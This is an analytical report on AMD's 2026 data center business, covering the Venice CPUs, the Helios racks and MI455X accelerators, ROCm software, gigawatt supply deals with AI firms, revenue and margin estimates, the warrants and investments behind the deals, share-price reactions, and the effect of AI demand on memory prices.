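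AMD advertises that Venice supports up to 2.8 times as many "agents per watt" as Arm's chip, but it didn't run any agents to get that figure. According to the footnote, it used the number of threads as a stand-in for the number of agents. A 400-watt version of Venice has 512 threads and Arm's 300-watt chip has 136, so Venice has about 2.8 times as many threads per watt.

The tests AMD did run are more informative and less one-sided. On Redis, a widely used database, Turin handled about 53% more requests than Amazon's Graviton5, which has the same number of cores. In video conversion, Graviton5 was about 6% faster than Turin. Venice beat Graviton5 by 44%, though it has a third more cores.

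## AI accelerators, Helios racks and gigawatt deals

Accelerators probably accounted for slightly more than half of the $3.5 billion rise in AMD's data center revenue. Most of the accelerators AMD sold in the second quarter of 2026 were from its Instinct MI350 series, launched a year earlier. AMD's multi-gigawatt deals with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are for the newer MI450 series, built into complete racks called Helios. AMD began shipping MI450 chips in volume only in the third quarter, so they did not contribute to the 107% rise.

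### What AMD sold in the second quarter

On the August call, AMD said AI companies were using more of its MI355X chips for training and inference, and that cloud providers were offering the MI350 series more widely. The MI355X is the fastest chip in that series and has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Customers usually buy it in servers that hold eight.

At least one of the big deals grew out of these earlier sales. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was already running MI355X chips when it signed its agreement in July, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026).

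AMD's names for the new generation overlap. The whole family is the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X for Helios and the MI430X for supercomputers, which need more precise arithmetic than AI does. The supply deals refer to the "MI450 Series", which for Helios has so far meant the MI455X.

### How a Helios rack works

A Helios rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators and 18 Venice processors. ServerNews' *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026) describes 18 nodes with four accelerators each. The rack therefore has one CPU for every four accelerators, while Su expects agents to bring the ratio to one-to-one. A customer that wants more CPUs for agents has to buy them separately.

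The rack uses three networks. The front-end network carries requests and stored data in and out, the scale-up network joins the 72 accelerators to one another, and the scale-out network joins the rack to other racks. AMD's *AI Compute for the Agentic Era* (2026) lists the Pensando chips that handle some of this traffic, along with ESUN, an industry effort to run scale-up links over Ethernet. Nvidia uses its own technology, NVLink, for scale-up links.

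The scale-up network is the main reason to buy a rack instead of separate servers. In an ordinary eight-chip server, the fast links connect only those eight chips, and data sent to other servers has to use a slower network. Large models don't fit on one chip, so the software divides each layer among several accelerators, which have to exchange partial results before the next layer begins. A model may have dozens of layers and runs through all of them for every token it generates, so slow links would leave the chips waiting much of the time. In Helios, a model can be spread over as many as 72 chips, all on the fast network.

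### Why memory matters for inference

An accelerator running a language model often spends more time fetching numbers than calculating with them. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, AMD's main test model for Helios, has about a trillion parameters (the internal numbers set in training) but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token.

If each parameter takes up half a byte, the chip has to read 16 gigabytes to produce one token. The MI455X can perform up to 40 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth*. Assume it can also read 20 terabytes a second from its HBM, a round figure for chips of this generation. Each parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so:

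time to read = 16 gigabytes ÷ 20,000 gigabytes per second = 0.8 milliseconds

time to calculate = 64 billion operations ÷ 40 quadrillion per second = 0.0016 milliseconds

Reading from memory takes 500 times as long as calculating. With only one user, nearly all of the chip's arithmetic power would go unused, and faster memory would help far more than faster arithmetic.

Operators get around this by serving many users together. The chip reads a parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token, so it needs fewer reads per token. The saving is smaller for a model like Kimi K2, because different users' tokens need different parameters. But each user also needs separate memory, because the model stores intermediate results for all the text in a conversation to avoid processing it again for each new token. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the conversation. When the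 HBM is full, the operator can't add another user.

Capacity therefore limits how many people a rack can serve at once, and bandwidth limits how quickly each of them gets an answer. Agents need more capacity because they work with long texts, such as whole files of code.

The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM, 50% more than the 288 gigabytes of Nvidia's Rubin chip. How much that helps depends on how many chips run the model. Kimi K2 would take up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it would need at least two of either chip. Two MI455X chips would have 364 gigabytes left over for users' conversations, compared with only 76 for two Rubin chips. Across a full rack of 72 chips, AMD's advantage in free memory shrinks to about 50%, because the model takes up very little of the total.

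On the August call, an analyst asked Su how much of Helios's performance came from the extra HBM, and whether it exposed AMD to rising memory prices. Su said that the largest models benefit most, that medium-sized ones may benefit less, and that AMD could reduce the memory for customers who didn't need it. AMD did so in November with the MI450X, which has less memory but the same Helios throughput, according to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026). If throughput is also the same on customers' own models, some buyers of the MI455X have been paying for HBM they don't need.

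### Helios beside Nvidia's rack

AMD compares Helios with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 accelerators.

| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| HBM per accelerator | 432 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| HBM per rack | 31 terabytes | 21 terabytes |
| CPUs | 18 Venice | 36 Vera |
| Cores per CPU | up to 256 | 88 |
| Links between accelerators | Ethernet-based | NVLink |

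Su told analysts that Helios delivers up to 15% more throughput than the competition at the same rack power, and up to 30% more tokens per dollar. Both figures are AMD's own. A footnote in AMD's launch announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), explains the second. AMD estimated how many tokens each rack would produce running Kimi K2 with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, averaged over several response speeds. It then divided by the projected hourly cost of each system. AMD made both estimates in July, before it had shipped Helios to customers.

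If the 15% and the 30% apply to the same work, AMD must have assumed that Helios costs about 12% less per hour than Nvidia's rack for the same power (1.15 ÷ 1.30 = 0.88). Roughly half of the claimed advantage would then come from price, and Nvidia could remove that half by charging less.

AMD's other comparisons also need careful reading. It advertises its MI350P, a card for ordinary servers, as giving up to 4.2 times as many tokens per dollar as the competition. That test used Nvidia's H200 NVL, which is two generations older than Rubin, and 4.2 was the best result from nine levels of load. AMD also says the MI455X has 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X. The new chip has about four times the peak arithmetic speed and 1.5 times the memory, so most of the claimed gain must come from elsewhere, presumably the links between chips, better software and the choice of test.

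Helios looks competitive with Nvidia's rack on paper, and clearly ahead in memory capacity, but AMD's estimates aren't enough to establish that it is faster. The customers' decisions are probably better evidence, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic can test chips on their own models before committing to gigawatts of them. But those companies are short of computing power and want a second supplier to help them bargain with Nvidia, so they might buy from AMD even if Nvidia's rack were somewhat better.

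### ROCm and CUDA

Software limits how fast an accelerator can run. Most AI developers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls kernels, small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, on a particular kind of chip. A poor kernel can waste most of the chip's speed by failing to keep it busy.

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, dates from 2007, and programs written for it run only on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and its customers have since built up a large stock of tuned kernels, libraries and debugging tools, which many programmers know how to use. New research code often appears for CUDA first. A company that switches to AMD has to convert and retune its own kernels and find errors that nobody has seen before, which can cost more than it saves on the hardware.

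AMD's equivalent is ROCm, which is open source. Switching can be fairly easy for developers who stay within PyTorch or a standard inference program such as vLLM, because AMD has already supplied the kernels these programs need. Su told analysts that more than three million models run on AMD's chips without changes, though that doesn't mean they run fast. She also said that ROCm.ai, the version AMD introduced in July, gives more than three times the inference performance of ROCm 7 across a broad range of models. The gain is impressive, but it implies that customers on the older software had been getting less than a third of the inference performance their hardware could deliver.

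Coding agents may make developers less dependent on CUDA. ROCm.ai lets agents such as Claude and Codex write kernels for AMD chips and convert existing ones. On the November call, Su said that one Anthropic engineer, working with Claude, got the company's latest model running well on MI355X hardware in a weekend, according to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026). ROCm 10, which AMD released in the third quarter, can look for bottlenecks in a program, apply a fix and check the result. Su said this cuts weeks of engineering to hours.

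The weekend story comes from a supplier describing its customer, and Anthropic's engineers are not typical. Nvidia's users can also use the same agents to tune CUDA code. But a tool that makes converting code easier helps AMD more than Nvidia, because the difficulty of conversion kept many customers from leaving Nvidia.

CUDA's advantage was already smallest for the companies that have signed AMD's biggest deals. A large AI developer runs a few models on an enormous number of chips, so it can afford to pay engineers to tune each model by hand. OpenAI also has its own kernel language, Triton, which works on both Nvidia and AMD chips. A university laboratory with dozens of small projects would lose much more by switching.

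### The deals with OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft

AMD sizes its largest supply agreements by the electric power that the delivered systems will draw.

| Customer | Size | Announced | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | October 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
| Meta | 6 gigawatts | February 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | July 2026 | First gigawatt from the first half of 2027 |
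| Microsoft | "At scale", with no figure in gigawatts | Summer 2026 | First racks running in the third quarter of 2026 |

OpenAI's agreement with AMD covers several generations of Instinct chips, starting with the MI450 series. In July 2026, OpenAI expected to begin bringing Helios racks online in the fourth quarter and to speed up the rollout through 2027. Meta's agreement also covers more than one generation. Both agreements give the customer warrants on AMD shares, whereas AMD will invest in Anthropic.

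As part of their hardware deal, Anthropic and AMD will also use Claude to tune programs for Instinct and develop ROCm, and AMD will use Claude in its own product development. Microsoft will run Helios in its Azure cloud for its own AI services and customers' models. AMD also names Oracle, the Saudi company HUMAIN and several smaller cloud firms as Helios customers.

The three deals with stated capacities total 14 gigawatts, but these are not all firm orders. Anthropic's figure is a maximum, and the OpenAI and Meta deals run for years, so plans can change. OpenAI's own accelerator may also one day compete with AMD's for space in the same data centers.

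The customers may also overlap. Su said that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were coordinating their plans with cloud providers. If Oracle or Microsoft buys a Helios rack and rents it to one of those three companies, the rack could count toward both the cloud provider's purchases and the renter's gigawatt deal with AMD.

### From gigawatts to revenue

On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya told Su he understood AMD's announcements to imply about 3 gigawatts in 2027, and its warrants to imply at least $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt. Su confirmed neither figure. She said AMD had spoken of "double-digit billions" per gigawatt and was "still in that range".

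Multiplying Arya's figures gives:

3 gigawatts × $15 billion = $45 billion

The lowest double-digit figure, $10 billion, would give a total of $30 billion, and $20 billion would give $60 billion. Even $30 billion is nearly twice the entire Data Center segment's 2025 revenue.

The price of a rack offers a rough check on the $15 billion. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, put it at $5 million to $5.5 million. At that price, $15 billion buys between 2,700 and 3,000 racks, or about 200,000 accelerators. A gigawatt would give each rack about 350 kilowatts, including power for cooling. If each rack needed only 250 kilowatts, a gigawatt would power 4,000 racks and customers would pay $20 billion to $22 billion. AMD's revenue would be lower, because some of that would go to the companies that build and sell the systems, such as HPE and Dell. The $15 billion seems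 reasonable, but it could easily be off by a few billion in either direction.

The $45 billion can be compared with AMD's own forecasts. In August, AMD expected data center revenue to more than double in 2027. In its November forecasts, the segment made up 80% or more of about $94 billion in total revenue.

To turn these into dollars, start with 2026. Data Center revenue for the year will be about $33 billion if the fourth quarter goes as AMD forecast and its other businesses hold steady. About half of that should be EPYC. Server processors were the larger part in the second quarter, and 东方财富网 reported that accelerators would overtake them in the fourth. With server processors growing by 70% (August) or 100% (November), the rest of the calculation looks like this, in billions of dollars:

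| 2027 | August forecast | November forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center revenue, at least | 66 | 75 |
| Server processors | 28 | 33 |
| Left for accelerators | 38 | 42 |
| Per gigawatt, if AMD delivers 3 gigawatts | 12.7 | 14 |

Arya's $45 billion is a little above both results, which is about as close as one could expect given that AMD's forecasts are minimums ("more than"). The $30 billion case doesn't fit, because AMD would need either more than 3 gigawatts or more than $10 billion per gigawatt.

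The estimate for EPYC is the weakest part of this calculation. If EPYC made up 45% of the segment in 2026 instead of half, the November forecast would leave more for accelerators, about $45 billion, while a 55% share would reduce that to about $39 billion. Helios racks also contain EPYC processors, so some revenue might belong in either row, although 18 Venice chips at full list price make up only about 5% of a rack's price.

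Timing could matter more, because AMD records revenue when it delivers equipment, which the customer may not switch on until months later. Some systems that start running in 2027 will count toward AMD's 2026 revenue, and some of its sales in late 2027 will be for data centers that open in 2028.

The forecast also depends heavily on a few buyers. About $40 billion of accelerator revenue would be more than AMD's total revenue in 2025, and most of it would have to come from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the cloud companies that serve them. If one of these customers fell a year behind with its buildings or power supply, AMD could miss the forecast even with a good product. In November, an analyst asked whether customers would have the money and land for roughly 3 gigawatts. Kovar quoted Su's answer that AMD knew which data centers and locations its GPUs were going to. In the part Kovar quoted,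 Su addressed land and power but not financing.

### AMD's share of AI computing

AMD remains a small supplier of accelerators. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, about twelve times AMD's $4.3 billion for nearly the same months. AMD's record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was only a sixth of Nvidia's revenue a year earlier.

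AMD's market estimates suggest that it had roughly 2% to 4% of the $200 billion accelerator market. This assumes that EPYC brought in $8.7 billion to $12 billion in 2025, leaving $4.6 billion to $7.9 billion for the rest of the Data Center segment. AMD's share of the computing power sold was perhaps a little higher, because it tends to charge less than Nvidia for similar performance.

AMD's forecast of a $1.4 trillion market in 2030 implies growth of about 48% a year. At that rate, customers would spend about $295 billion in 2026 and $435 billion in 2027. AMD's share would be about 6% in 2026, and $42 billion of accelerator sales would raise it to about 10% in 2027. That would be a big change for AMD, but Nvidia and companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon, would still have the rest of the market.

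This is AMD's share of new sales. Its share of the world's installed AI computing power would rise more slowly, because accelerators stay in use for years.

### The state of Helios in late 2026

AMD has kept to its schedule so far. In July, The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipments would begin in the coming months. In August, AMD told analysts that shipments would start before the end of September. In November, Su said that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running.

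Su said customers were running their latest models on these early systems, but 박, citing Reuters, wrote that Meta was testing its first ones. 杨 (2026) reported in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* that Su expected deployments to rise sharply in the fourth quarter, when Lenovo, HPE, Dell and Supermicro were due to start delivering.

AMD's forecasts allow a guess at the size of that rise. Accelerators would make up more than half of the roughly $12.2 billion implied for the Data Center segment in the fourth quarter, or at least $6.1 billion. In the third quarter they were less than half of $8.5 billion, or at most $4.3 billion. If the $1.8 billion difference were all Helios, at $15 billion per gigawatt, AMD would deliver about 0.12 gigawatts in the fourth quarter. The real figure could be two or three times as high if customers are buying fewer MI350 chips as they switch to Helios. Even then, it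 would be well below the 0.75 gigawatts a quarter that AMD would have to average to deliver 3 gigawatts in 2027.

Su has said that the first quarter of 2027 will bring another step up. Whether AMD can keep increasing output at that rate depends on its suppliers. EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026) reported that she described supply conditions as favorable. 东方财富网's summary of the same call was less positive, reporting that demand exceeded supply and that HBM was among the components limiting growth. The two accounts can both be accurate because AMD had secured more supply since August, but customers had also raised their orders.

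AMD plans to release a new rack every year. The next, Helios 500, is due in 2027 with MI500 accelerators and faster links, some of them optical. Several AI developers are already working with AMD on plans to install gigawatts of Helios 500 capacity. AMD will therefore have to launch Helios 500 in the same year that it tries to deliver most of the original Helios racks.

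## What the growth costs and why the shares fell

AMD's shares fell nearly 9% in after-hours trading on the day it reported its record second quarter. Many investors had hoped for an even stronger forecast, and AMD had spent far more cash than analysts predicted. The quarter's expenses also leave out part of the cost of AMD's growth, because the company supports some of its largest customers with shares, investments and guarantees.

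### How big the fall was

The shares rose more than 7% on the day of the results, before they came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue, but its stock falls* (2026). The 9% figure for the fall after the results comes from a Reuters report in The Standard. *AMD falls as investors demand bigger AI payoff* (Singh and Agarwal, 2026) reports a smaller fall of 6.6% during the next day's trading, with the shares at $482.53. That implies a price of about $517 just before the results and about $483 a day earlier, so anyone who held the shares through both days ended up roughly where they started.

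The August fall was fairly ordinary for AMD. After the ten reports before November 2026, its shares moved an average of 8.4% in either direction, according to a CNBC calculation cited in EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). Even after the August fall, the shares were up 131% since the start of the year, according to Pedone in *3 reasons AMD's stock is falling*.

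### The explanations given at the time

AMD beat the published estimates for revenue and profit. The estimates in the table come from Reuters' report, except the one for capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as equipment and buildings. That estimate comes from *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis for the data service Visible Alpha.

| | Analysts expected | AMD reported or forecast |
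|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | $11.28 billion | $11.54 billion |
| Second-quarter Data Center revenue | $6.48 billion | $6.72 billion |
| Second-quarter adjusted profit per share | $1.62 | $1.66 |
| Third-quarter revenue | $12.52 billion | about $13 billion |
| Second-quarter capital expenditure | $309 million | $808 million |

The most common explanation was that investors had expected more than these estimates. Published estimates come from analysts at banks and brokers, but the funds that buy the shares make their own forecasts and rarely publish them. Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon suspected that those private forecasts had risen after Intel's strong results in July. SiliconANGLE noted that some analysts expected third-quarter revenue of more than $14 billion. AMD's actual figure of $13.4 billion beat its own forecast but fell short of that. Supply limited how much higher revenue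 could go, and J.P. Morgan's analysts expected TSMC's advanced chipmaking and packaging capacity to stay tight through 2027.

AMD's share price was vulnerable to even a small disappointment. At $482.53, the shares cost about 63 times the $7.68 a share that analysts expected AMD to earn in 2026. Most of that price depends on profits several years away. Su told analysts that AMD would exceed the goal of $20 a share it had set in 2025. Earnings of $20 would bring the ratio down to 24, but many shareholders had presumably already expected something like that.

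This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, because people could give it for any fall after good results. The 7% rise earlier that day is some evidence for it.

Sharma blamed capital expenditure, as SiliconANGLE did in its headline. AMD's capital expenditure had risen in a year from $282 million to $808 million, or from 3.7% of revenue to 7%, which is a lot for a company without chip factories. But AMD spent only about $500 million more than analysts expected, and it lost close to $59 billion in market value, according to Reuters. The spending could explain such a loss only if investors took it as a sign of much more to come. Analysts did raise their estimates of AMD's 2026 capital expenditure by 84% and cut their estimates of its free cash flow by 14%. But they also raised their profit estimates, so they didn't think the business had become worse.

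Gross margin was another complaint. AMD forecast 56% for the third quarter, the same as in the second, and J.P. Morgan's Harlan Sur wrote that this was modestly below what investors had told him they expected. One percentage point on $13 billion of revenue is $130 million of gross profit. SiliconANGLE's *AMD’s revenue and profit jump again, but stock falls as margins disappoint* (2025) reported that the shares fell in late trading in November 2025 after a disappointing margin forecast. A year later, AMD forecast a lower margin of about 55%, but its shares rose in late trading. Revenue was growing fast enough to make up for the lower margin. A 55% margin on the $17 billion it forecast is $9.4 billion of gross profit, compared with $7.3 billion for 56% of $13 billion.

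Singh and Agarwal added that Elon Musk had decided to build SpaceX's computing infrastructure exclusively with Nvidia's chips. This is the only one of the four explanations that would account for both the 3.3% rise in Nvidia's shares early the next day and the fall in AMD's. It probably mattered less on the first evening, when Reuters described AMD's 9% fall without mentioning SpaceX. AMD had not named SpaceX among its Helios customers, so it lost a possible buyer but no announced sales.

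High expectations seem to explain most of the fall. Capital expenditure probably added to it, because it was the only figure in the table clearly worse than analysts had predicted.

### The shares after the November results

AMD's shares fell 10.9% on 30 October and another 7.5% on 2 November, the day before it reported its third quarter. That took them to $466.84, about 3% below the price after the August fall. Intel had issued a weak forecast on 29 October, and investors were questioning whether spending on AI would pay off.

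After the results, AMD's shares rose more than 7% in extended trading, according to MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026). This time the company's forecasts were clearly above analysts' expectations. AMD forecast $17 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with analysts' $16.3 billion, and targeted 80% growth for 2027, compared with about 77% in their models.

The gain doesn't seem to have lasted. dpa-AFX's *KI-Boom heizt AMD-Wachstum weiter an* (2026) reported the next day that the shares were falling. Extended trading has far fewer buyers and sellers than the normal session, so the first reaction to results is often a poor guide to how the shares will trade once that session opens.

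### Why accelerators have a lower margin than server processors

AMD doesn't publish gross margin by product, but its margin is almost certainly lower on Instinct accelerators than on EPYC server processors. An EPYC chip is mostly AMD's own design, and the server maker buys the memory separately. An Instinct accelerator includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AMD has to buy from a memory manufacturer. AMD can pass that cost on to the customer, but it can't easily charge a large markup on memory that another company made.

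If a processor costs $4,000 to make and sells for $10,000, its gross margin is 60%. If AMD adds $3,000 of memory and raises the price by the same amount, it still earns $6,000, but the margin falls to 46%. A Helios rack contains many more bought-in parts. Customers that order gigawatts of accelerators can also demand a lower price. When HBM prices rise, AMD has to raise its own prices or accept less profit. Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) lists HBM costs among the risks to AMD's margin on AI products.

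AMD's forecasts allow a rough estimate of the difference. If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, revenue will exceed the second quarter's by about $5.5 billion and gross profit by about $2.9 billion. The extra sales would have a gross margin of about 52%, below the 56% AMD was already earning. Under the earlier fourth-quarter assumptions, accelerators would supply about $3.3 billion of the extra revenue and server processors about $2.2 billion. If the gross margin on the extra server processors is 60% to 65%, which is a guess, the margin on the extra accelerators is roughly 43% to 47%.

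A lower margin can still mean more money per chip. Sharma gives average second-quarter prices of $18,561 for an accelerator and $1,547 for a server processor. AMD would earn about $8,350 on the accelerator at a 45% margin and about $930 on the processor at a 60% margin.

Sharma also puts accelerator revenue at $2.8 billion and server processor revenue at $3.9 billion, both within the ranges estimated earlier. She calculates that accelerator revenue grew 209%, faster than AMD's "more than doubled" suggests.

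### Why free cash flow fell

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. AMD's fell from $2,566 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $1,558 million in the second, even though revenue rose 13%. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from AMD's cash flow statements. Working capital here means the money tied up in unpaid customer bills, inventory and advance payments, less what AMD owes to others.

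| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations before working capital | 2,499 | 3,096 | +597 |
| Changes in working capital | +456 | −730 | −1,186 |
| Capital expenditure | −389 | −808 | −419 |
| **Free cash flow** | **2,566** | **1,558** | **−1,008** |

The business brought in more cash, but the increase went into working capital. Customers owed AMD $7.3 billion at the end of June, up from $6.0 billion at the end of March. AMD also added to its inventory and paid some suppliers in advance to secure future deliveries.

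An increase in AMD's unpaid bills to suppliers added $2,274 million to the quarter's cash flow. If those bills had stayed level, free cash flow would have been about minus $700 million. AMD attributed most of the increase to the timing of payments, so much of the benefit should reverse when the bills come due. Analysts cut their estimates of third-quarter free cash flow by 47%.

Second-quarter free cash flow was still 32% higher than a year earlier. A fast-growing hardware company often has to pay for chips months before its customers pay for the finished product, and AMD had the money to do so, with $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It also had $30.3 billion of purchase commitments, of which $17.4 billion was due in the second half of 2026. In August it borrowed another $4.75 billion, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That was more than its entire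 debt in June.

### The $483 million investment gain

AMD's GAAP net income rose 66% from the first quarter to the second, from $1,383 million to $2,297 million. Over the same period, gains on long-term investments rose from $66 million to $483 million, a pre-tax increase equal to almost half of the increase in net income.

Most of the gain came from shares AMD already owned in companies that went public during the quarter. Once the shares had a market price, AMD had to record their higher value as profit, although it hadn't sold them. Sale restrictions covered $1.1 billion of its listed shares, and the last of them expire in October 2028. The gain brought in no cash in the quarter, and it could turn into a loss if share prices fall before AMD can sell.

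### The warrants given to OpenAI and Meta

AMD's supply deals with OpenAI and Meta each included a warrant, which is a right to buy AMD shares later at a fixed price. Each warrant covers up to 160 million shares at one cent a share, so a customer that meets every condition would pay $1.6 million for almost 9% of today's AMD.

The warrants vest, or are earned, in several parts. The customer has to buy specified amounts of Instinct accelerators, directly or through an approved third party such as a cloud provider, and AMD's share price has to reach specified targets. After a part vests, the customer still has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares. OpenAI has until October 2030 to use its warrant and Meta has until February 2031. No part of either warrant had vested by 27 June 2026, so the warrants had no effect on the second-quarter results.

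The value of one warrant can be compared with the revenue from the 6 gigawatts it is meant to encourage. At the price on the day after the August results:

160 million shares × $482.53 ÷ 6 gigawatts = $12.9 billion per gigawatt

At Arya's figure of $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt, the customer would receive AMD shares worth 86% of what it paid. At the share price at the start of 2026, about $213, those shares would have been worth $5.7 billion per gigawatt, a 38% discount.

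The discount is unusual because its size depends on AMD's share price. AMD still receives full payment in cash, and its existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. If both customers earned all their shares, AMD would have about 20% more shares, and a 1% stake would shrink to 0.84%.

At the August price, the shares would be worth more than AMD is likely to earn from the racks. A gigawatt sold for $15 billion at a 45% gross margin brings in $6.75 billion of gross profit, and the warrant costs shareholders more than that whenever the share price is above about $253. The deals may still have been worthwhile, because the orders from OpenAI and Meta probably helped push the price so far above that level. If the shares fell back to $213, the customers would receive much less, and any parts of the warrant with higher price targets might never vest. Still, AMD gave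 a very large discount, and cutting the price of the racks by a fixed amount would have been cheaper.

The 86% is a rough figure because it assumes that every part vests and that the number of shares is the same for each gigawatt. Later generations of accelerators may also bring in more revenue per gigawatt.

### Investments, leases and guarantees

AMD supports demand in several other ways:

| Commitment | Amount | Terms |
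|---|---|---|
| Investment in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Depends on deployment milestones |
| Purchase of Meta shares | $1 billion | Part of an equity offering in October 2026 |
| Guarantees of partners' data center leases | Up to $4.1 billion | Terms of up to 15 years |
| AMD's own new data center leases | $9.5 billion | Terms of up to 16 years, starting in 2027 and 2028 |

Unlike with the warrants, AMD pays money in the Anthropic deal and receives shares in its customer. The $5 billion investment comes to $2.5 billion for each of the 2 gigawatts, about a sixth of Arya's $15 billion. If AMD pays a fair price for the shares, the investment is financing, not a discount. AMD disclosed new investment commitments of the same amount, up to $5.0 billion through 2028, in its quarterly report but did not name the recipient.

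Wheatley reported the Meta purchase. Meta therefore has a warrant on AMD's shares, and AMD owns some of Meta's.

In late July, AMD also secured up to 2.5 gigawatts of capacity from the data center operator Core Scientific. AMD is the customer in this deal, and it received warrants to buy Core Scientific's shares. It presumably wants the space for companies that would buy its accelerators but have nowhere to put them. The $9.5 billion of new leases may include part of this agreement, but that amount is too small to cover all 2.5 gigawatts. Over 16 years, it would be less than $240 million per gigawatt a year, and data center space usually rents for well over $1 billion per gigawatt a year.

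With a lease guarantee, AMD promises to pay a partner's rent if the partner defaults. This lets a young company rent a building from an owner who wouldn't otherwise trust it to pay for 15 years. AMD wrote that it may receive warrants in exchange. AMD could owe at most $4.1 billion under these guarantees, and that maximum shrinks as the partners pay their rent.

AMD's $30.3 billion of purchase commitments also include computing capacity it has agreed to rent from cloud companies for several years. AMD can use this capacity itself or pass it to others, and its commitment shrinks if the cloud company finds another customer. If the capacity runs on its Instinct accelerators, AMD is renting back chips it sold.

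### Whether the deals are circular

Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. For example, if AMD invested $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spent it on Helios racks, AMD would report $5 billion of sales even though no money had come from outside the two companies. Similarly, OpenAI could sell AMD shares from its warrant to pay for its next order, and the investors who bought the shares would then be paying for the racks.

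A big order can also raise AMD's share price, which makes the warrants more valuable and the next order easier to afford. But if enthusiasm for AI faded, AMD's shares would fall, and its customers would lose part of their discount just as it became harder for them to raise money. If a partner then failed, it would stop buying accelerators and leave AMD to pay the partner's rent, while AMD's investments in other AI companies also lost value. AMD has $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, so each of these risks looks manageable on its own, but they are likely to occur together.

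Defenders reply that AMD pays only when customers buy. OpenAI and Meta don't earn shares just by announcing a plan, and Anthropic has to deploy AMD's systems to receive the full investment. The customers still have to find most of the money elsewhere. Reuters valued the Anthropic order at tens of billions of dollars. If it is worth $30 billion, AMD's investment would cover a sixth of it. The deals also let both sides share a risk that neither would want to take alone. A customer has to adapt its software to AMD's accelerators before it knows how well they will work at scale, and AMD has to order chips and memory before the customer's data center is ready.

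The objection is weak when applied to the second-quarter results. The warrants had not vested, and more than half of Data Center revenue came from server processors. AMD spent $435 million on long-term investments in the quarter. Even if all of that had gone to customers who immediately spent it on AMD's chips, Data Center revenue would have grown 94% without those purchases, instead of 107%. Lease guarantees may have helped some customers buy more, but AMD doesn't publish enough detail to estimate the effect.

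It applies much more strongly to the forecasts for 2027, when most of AMD's accelerator revenue would come from customers that receive its shares or its money. Their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders at full price, because these customers are getting Instinct accelerators at a large discount or with financing. Purchases by Microsoft and Oracle would be stronger evidence because AMD has announced no warrants for either company, although some of the racks they buy may be for OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic.

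## How demand for AI raised memory prices for everyone else

A gigabyte of DRAM cost about four and a half times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, mainly because manufacturers couldn't make enough memory to meet demand from AI data centers. The building boom that doubled AMD's data center revenue also made graphics cards, consoles and PCs more expensive to produce. AMD's PC processor sales grew anyway, so memory prices alone can't explain the fall in gaming revenue.

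### How AI servers take memory from other buyers

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make roughly 90% of the world's DRAM. DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers, GDDR is a faster type for graphics cards, and HBM goes beside AI accelerators. The companies make every type from silicon wafers in the same kind of factory, and they can move wafers from one type to another much sooner than they can build a new factory.

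Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest generation of HBM, took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same amount of memory. HBM needs more wafers because the vertical connections between stacked chips take up space on each chip, and one faulty chip can spoil the whole stack. A maker therefore gives up about three gigabytes of DDR5 for every gigabyte of HBM it adds.

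A Helios rack contains 31 terabytes of HBM. At three gigabytes of DDR5 per gigabyte of HBM, the same wafers could have produced 93 terabytes of DDR5, enough for about 5,800 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At 3,000 racks per gigawatt, one gigawatt of Helios racks uses as many wafers as the memory for about 17 million laptops. PC makers sold somewhat under 300 million machines worldwide in 2025.

Data centers also buy a lot of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that tracks memory prices, reported in *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) that cloud companies ordered more general-purpose servers, as well as AI servers, as AI companies moved from training models to running them for users. A server with one terabyte of DRAM has as much memory as 64 of those laptops. Every new server needs memory, so AMD's growing EPYC sales also added to the shortage.

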